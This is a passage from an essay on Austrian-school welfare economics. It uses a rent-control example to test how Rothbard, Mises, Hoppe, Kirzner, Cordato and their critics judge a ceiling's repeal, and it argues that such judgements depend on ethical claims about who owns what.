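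Under strong indeterminacy, efficiency gives no reason to intervene or to refrain. Weak indeterminacy restores part of the case for laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone. If intervention never raises social utility and may lower it, a country without rent control could lose by introducing it and can't gain. But where rent control already exists, repeal hurts Ana, so by the same reasoning repeal can't raise social utility either, and the argument favours whatever law is in force.

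The last problem concerns markets. Caplan's reply about envy implies that economists who count unseen losses can't say that Ben's lease raised social utility. Weak indeterminacy makes this worse, because a single envious neighbour would be enough to show that the lease did not raise it.

### Repeal and the tenant's lost protection

Suppose the legislature repeals the $800 ceiling. The landlord ends Ana's tenancy and lets the flat to Ben for $1,500. By signing the new lease, the landlord and Ben show that they both expect to gain. Ana took no part in it, and she has lost a legal protection worth $200 a month to her.

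Followers of Rothbard have discussed the same problem using the Corn Laws, whose repeal British landlords opposed. According to Mises Wire's *Rothbardian Welfare Economics*, the landlords' protests didn't show that repeal harmed them, because they might have been lying or playing a game, but the voluntary contracts they made afterwards showed that they benefited from the free market. By this reasoning, Ana's complaints don't show that she was harmed, but signing a lease somewhere else would show that she gained.

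A lease shows only how someone ranked the options available at the time, so Ana's new lease doesn't prove that repeal did her no harm. If it did, the landlord's old lease would also prove that the ceiling did him no harm. His complaints might be lies too, and by letting the flat to Ana for $800 he showed that he preferred the rent to an empty flat.

A Rothbardian could reply that the government threatened the landlord with force, but a court will also send someone to remove Ana if she refuses to leave after repeal. Patrick Gunning, an economist who defends Mises against Rothbard, argues in *Austrian Welfare Economics?* (2003) that a modern market economy needs a government strong enough to enforce property rights. The Rothbardian must therefore say that force against Ana protects the landlord's property while force against the landlord invades it, which is already a claim about who has the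 right to the flat.

Slenzok and Dominiak (2023), in *Is the Austrian School Value-Free?*, argue that economics in Rothbard's tradition relies on such claims throughout. Rothbard counts an action as voluntary only if the person isn't responding to an unjust act, such as a threat against his body or his rightful property. Calling an exchange voluntary is therefore a judgement about justice, and so an ethical one. Rothbard nearly acknowledged this in 1973, when he wrote that an economist without a theory of just property "cannot even define a free market".

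Some definitions of voluntary action don't require a theory of justice. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a man acts freely when he throws his goods overboard for fear that his ship will sink. By that definition, so does a man who hands his purse to a robber. But then the landlord also acts freely when he charges $800 to avoid a fine, so Rothbard can no longer infer a loss from the threat.

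Mises tried to define ownership without ethics as well. For economic purposes, he wrote, the owner of a room is whoever lives in it at the time. Slenzok and Dominiak find this startling, because it matters a great deal to the economy whether a landlord can evict a tenant who doesn't pay, or sell the building. Mises's definition would also make Ana the owner of the flat.

| Meaning of ownership | Owner under the ceiling | Effect of repeal |
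|---|---|---|
| Physically having the flat | Ana, who lives there | The landlord can take it from her |
| Having the rights that current law grants | The landlord, subject to Ana's right to stay for $800 | Ana's right passes to the landlord |
| Holding a just title that goes back to the first user | The landlord, if his title is good | An invasion of his property ends |

Rothbard used the last of these meanings. He took it from John Locke, who held that people come to own unclaimed things by mixing their labour with them.

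Hans-Hermann Hoppe tried to reach the same result from the Pareto criterion, without a separate theory of justice. As Mises Wire explains his argument, someone who starts using unowned land shows that he gains by it. Nobody else loses, because others could have taken the land first and showed, by not doing so, that they attached no value to it. The voluntary exchanges that follow benefit everyone who takes part.

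But a farmer who meant to plough the land next spring, or who was still travelling to it, did value the land. Failing to act is poor evidence of not caring, as Fegley and Israel pointed out about the man who let a thief take his fridge. Slenzok and Dominiak add that Hoppe must still identify which later exchanges count as voluntary, and that he uses Rothbard's definition to do so, which makes his argument rely on the theory of justice again. Even if Hoppe were right about the first user, the landlord would still have to show that the land reached him without being stolen.

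Exchanges between thieves show why the order matters. If one thief swaps a stolen watch for another's stolen bicycle, both show they expect to gain, but few people would conclude that social utility has risen. Czyżniewski (2024), in *Are there really any errors in the Austrian theory of welfare?*, discusses such exchanges and argues that property rights must exist before any exchange can happen. If Ana has a right to stay in the flat, the landlord and Ben are trading something that partly belongs to her.

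Economists therefore can't set Ana's loss aside without first deciding who has the right to the flat. They could avoid deciding by making their conclusions conditional: if the landlord has the full right, the ceiling takes something from him, and if Ana has a right to stay, repeal takes something from her. This requires no ethical judgement, but it gives the legislature no guidance on what to do. Slenzok and Dominiak think Austrian economists can't take this approach anyway, because Austrians want their definitions to capture what a free market really is, not just to be convenient.

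Slenzok and Dominiak don't regard any of this as a reason to abandon Rothbard's economics. They think Austrian economists should openly admit their ethical commitments so that people can examine them. That would be more honest, but it would make the welfare theory largely redundant. Once someone has decided that the landlord may justly let the flat to anyone he likes, saying that this raises social utility adds nothing.

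### Leaving the verdict to ethics

Rothbard accepted much of this criticism. In *Praxeology, Value Judgments, and Public Policy*, which he contributed to *The Foundations of Modern Austrian Economics* (1976), he objected to economists who recommend policies on the ground that everyone would agree to them. Requiring unanimous consent "freezes the status quo", and economics can't show that the status quo is just. He described a British parliamentary debate on abolishing slavery, in which some speakers insisted on compensating the masters. Benjamin Pearson, a member of the free-trading Manchester school, said he had thought it was the slaves who should have been compensated.

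Rothbard concluded that economists can describe a policy's effects, but that judging whether the policy is right requires ethics. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he compared this to judging food. People need to know what a food does to the body to decide sensibly whether it is good to eat, but that knowledge alone isn't enough to decide.

On this view, economists lose little by giving up the word "inefficient", because they can still predict shortages. With a rent ceiling of $1,400, only Ben wants the flat and he gets it. At $800, two people want the one flat. At $500, two people want it and the landlord won't let it to either. The shortage grows from zero to one to two, so economists can at least rank the ceilings by the shortages they cause. They can also still use Mises's argument that communist planners can't compare costs with revenues when land and machines have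 no market prices.

Whether a shortage is bad is a separate question. With or without the $800 ceiling, one person lives in the flat and one doesn't. Removing the ceiling ends the shortage only because Ana isn't willing to pay $1,500.

The prediction also relies on a kind of knowledge that Rothbard excluded from welfare economics. To say that two people would want the flat at $800, an economist must know what Ben would do at a rent nobody has offered him. Rothbard could answer that the law of demand follows from the logic of choice, so a lower price never reduces the amount people want to buy. But logic can't show whether $800 is low enough to cause a shortage. If economists may predict a shortage by estimating what Ben would do, they could use the same estimate to conclude that he would join in a buyout.

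Rothbard also thought economists should not recommend policies unless they could support them with a coherent ethical system. The economist Henry Simons had defended steeply progressive taxes by calling inequality "evil or unlovely". Rothbard replied that somebody could defend killing all short people in the same words. Rothbard's own system gave liberty overriding value and condemned every form of state control.

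Someone who shares that system has a strong reason to oppose rent control that doesn't depend on anyone's utility. But a right to charge any rent equally rules out ceilings of $1,400 and $800, so ranking them requires another principle about how serious different violations are. Rothbard's welfare theory also gives no reason to reject the belief that a tenant acquires a claim to her home after living there for twenty years.

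### Whether a ceiling achieves its supporters' aims

Mises thought economists could criticise policies without an ethical system, by asking whether a measure does what its own supporters want. If it produces a result they dislike, an economist can call it a bad measure without bringing in her own values. Price control was one of his main examples. A government caps the price of a good because it considers that good vital, but the cap reduces the supply. Mises concluded that the control makes no sense from the government's own point of view.

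Applying the test to a ceiling meant to help tenants requires knowing what the supporters mean by help.

| Supporters' aim | Whether the $800 ceiling achieves it |
|---|---|
| Ana keeps her home at a rent well below what it is worth to her | Yes |
| More people have somewhere to live | No, because there is still only one flat |
| No tenant is worse off | No, because Ben loses $100 a month |
| Poorer tenants gain, even if richer ones lose | Yes, if Ana is poorer than Ben |

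The test can also rank ceilings, which Rothbard's theory can't do. If the aim is to benefit Ana, the $800 ceiling is better than the other two, because she gains nothing from either. The test can also identify better ways to achieve the same aim. The buyout is worth $400 a month to Ana and the ceiling only $200, so a supporter who cares about Ana's own ranking should want the law to let her and the landlord waive the ceiling. A supporter who wants people like Ana to remain in the neighbourhood might have good reason to oppose such waivers.

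Rothbard's 1976 essay criticises the test at length, asking how Mises could know what the supporters of price control want. Some might be socialists who see the controls as a step towards full collectivism. Egalitarians might welcome shortages because they stop the rich from using their money to buy more than the poor, and some people might hope for jobs running the controls. Others might care more about cheap goods now than about shortages later, and Mises had no grounds for calling them too impatient. Rothbard concluded that if even one supporter understands the consequences and still wants the policy, an economist can't call it bad without taking sides.

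Gunning, in *How to Be a Value-free Advocate of Laissez Faire*, replies that Mises never claimed to know what every supporter wanted. Mises took the aim from a supporter's argument and asked whether the policy would achieve it. If the aim is collectivism, price control may be a suitable means, and Gunning thinks Mises would have agreed. Mises raised this possibility in *Interference with the Structure of Prices*, a chapter of his treatise *Human Action*. In his other article, Gunning says that for Mises an economist's job was to evaluate arguments about policies, not the policies themselves.

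This is a good defence of a limited test. If a campaigner promises that a rent ceiling will create more homes, an economist can answer him without knowing his motives. But the economist has no answer to Ana, who wanted a cheap flat and got one. Nor can she say Ana ought to worry about shortages ten years from now, when Ana may be living somewhere else.

Mises wanted to show more than this. He thought that careful study of intervention would show that a free market best serves practically everyone's economic goals. According to Gunning, Mises assumed that people want to improve their material conditions and believed that socialists and interventionists wanted this as much as liberals did. Rothbard had evidence that people also want other things. He quoted William Rappard, who reported that the urban majority in Switzerland had repeatedly voted to subsidise farmers, knowing it would make them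 poorer, because they wanted a more agricultural country.

Judging policies by what most people want also leaves out everyone else. Rothbard imagined a society where the great majority hate redheads and want to kill them, and where redheads are so few that killing them would hardly reduce production. Someone who judges policies only by whether they achieve the majority's aims could not object. Rent control is a much milder case, but an economist who recommends repeal because it serves most people's aims is still deciding that Ana's loss matters less than their gains.

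### Coordination

Kirzner judges institutions by coordination, meaning how far they lead people to find and make exchanges that would benefit both sides. In his *Efficiency, Coordination, and the Market Economy* (1963), market prices are the main means of coordination, because they lead people to take account of conditions they may know nothing about. If the market rent is $1,500, Ana can tell that someone else would pay more for the flat than she would, even if she has never heard of Ben. She can't learn that from a controlled rent of $800.

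In *The meaning of market process*, Kirzner explains why overlooked opportunities can last. A landlord who asks too high a rent finds no tenant, so he soon learns to ask for less. But people who overlook a good deal aren't disappointed, and they may go on missing it for years. Kirzner thinks markets correct this mistake by rewarding anyone who notices it. If one person would sell something for $3 and another would pay $10 for it, an entrepreneur can buy it for $4 and sell it for $9.

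If the law allowed it, a broker could do the same with Ana's flat by paying the landlord $850 a month and Ana $250, charging Ben $1,500 and keeping $400. The landlord and Ana would each be $50 better off than under the ceiling, and Ben would be $100 better off. Because the law forbids the deal, nobody can profit from finding it, so nobody has much reason to look.

Coordination is therefore a good argument against forbidding such deals, but it is less useful for comparing the ceiling with repeal. After repeal, Ben has the flat and no deal remains that would benefit everyone involved, so people's decisions are better coordinated than before. But Ana has lost $200 a month. To call repeal an improvement, Kirzner would need a reason for putting coordination ahead of her loss.

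Gunning complains that Kirzner never properly explains why coordination matters. In his earlier work, Kirzner wrote of "the steady improvement of mankind" and "social improvement", but he didn't define either. If coordination matters because people get more of what they want, then it also matters that Ana gets less. If it matters for some other reason, Kirzner needs to say what it is.

Kirzner was more cautious about institutions than about markets. He imagined a country that measures in feet and inches but would be better off with the metric system. Nobody can profit from noticing this, because the benefit would go to everyone and no single person could make the change. Similarly, an official who realises that a rent ceiling with a waiver would leave all three people better off can't collect a share of their gains. So a housing law's survival for decades is poor evidence that it is the best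 one available, and the same is true of the property law that landlords rely on.

### Rules that let people carry out their plans

The economist Roy Cordato also judged institutions, asking in *Welfare Economics and Externalities in an Open-Ended Universe* (1992) how well a society's rules allow people to pursue their own goals over time. Many economists criticise markets because people's decisions can harm or benefit others in ways the decision-makers ignore. Gordon explains in *Toward a Deconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that some of these economists want the government to correct this, while others call for much less intervention. Cordato argued that the case for corrective taxes fails without perfect competition as a benchmark, and he preferred to compare sets of rules that people could actually live under.

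Cordato also disagreed with Rothbard about what a choice shows. Suppose Ben rents the flat and then finds that it is too damp to work in. Rothbard would say that the lease raised Ben's utility, because Ben expected to gain when he signed it. Cordato objected that people make choices one after another as part of larger plans, and that these plans can fail.

Mises Wire replies that economists can't know how satisfied people are afterwards, and also that free markets are best at keeping people satisfied afterwards, because they drive out sellers who disappoint their customers. These replies don't fit together well, because economists who can't know how satisfied people are afterwards also can't know which system satisfies them most.

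Cordato's approach supports some criticisms of rent control. A landlord who doesn't know what rent the law will allow next year will find it hard to plan repairs. A ban on subletting obstructs any plan that depends on a trade, including Ana's if she would like to move and use the money for something else. But Ana may also have chosen her job and her children's school because she expected to stay, and sudden repeal would upset those plans just as a sudden ceiling would upset the landlord's.

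Two sets of rules can be equally clear and stable, and both let people plan and trade, yet differ mainly in who gets paid. Under one, the landlord may charge whatever he can get. Under the other, Ana has a permanent right to rent the flat for $800, and she may sell that right. Cordato favoured private property and free exchange, but that doesn't settle the choice, because Ana's right would also be private and exchangeable. To choose between them, he would need a theory of who ought to own what, and Slenzok and Dominiak credit him with having noticed that Austrian welfare economics depends on one.

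People's everyday choices don't settle this either. Gunning notes that taking part in a market doesn't show that someone prefers its rules to slightly different ones. Someone might use the market every day and still want more protection from her own mistakes. When Ana signs a lease, she chooses among the flats available under the current law, not among laws. An economist might learn more from people who move between cities with different rent laws, although these people are also choosing between different jobs, schools and neighbours.
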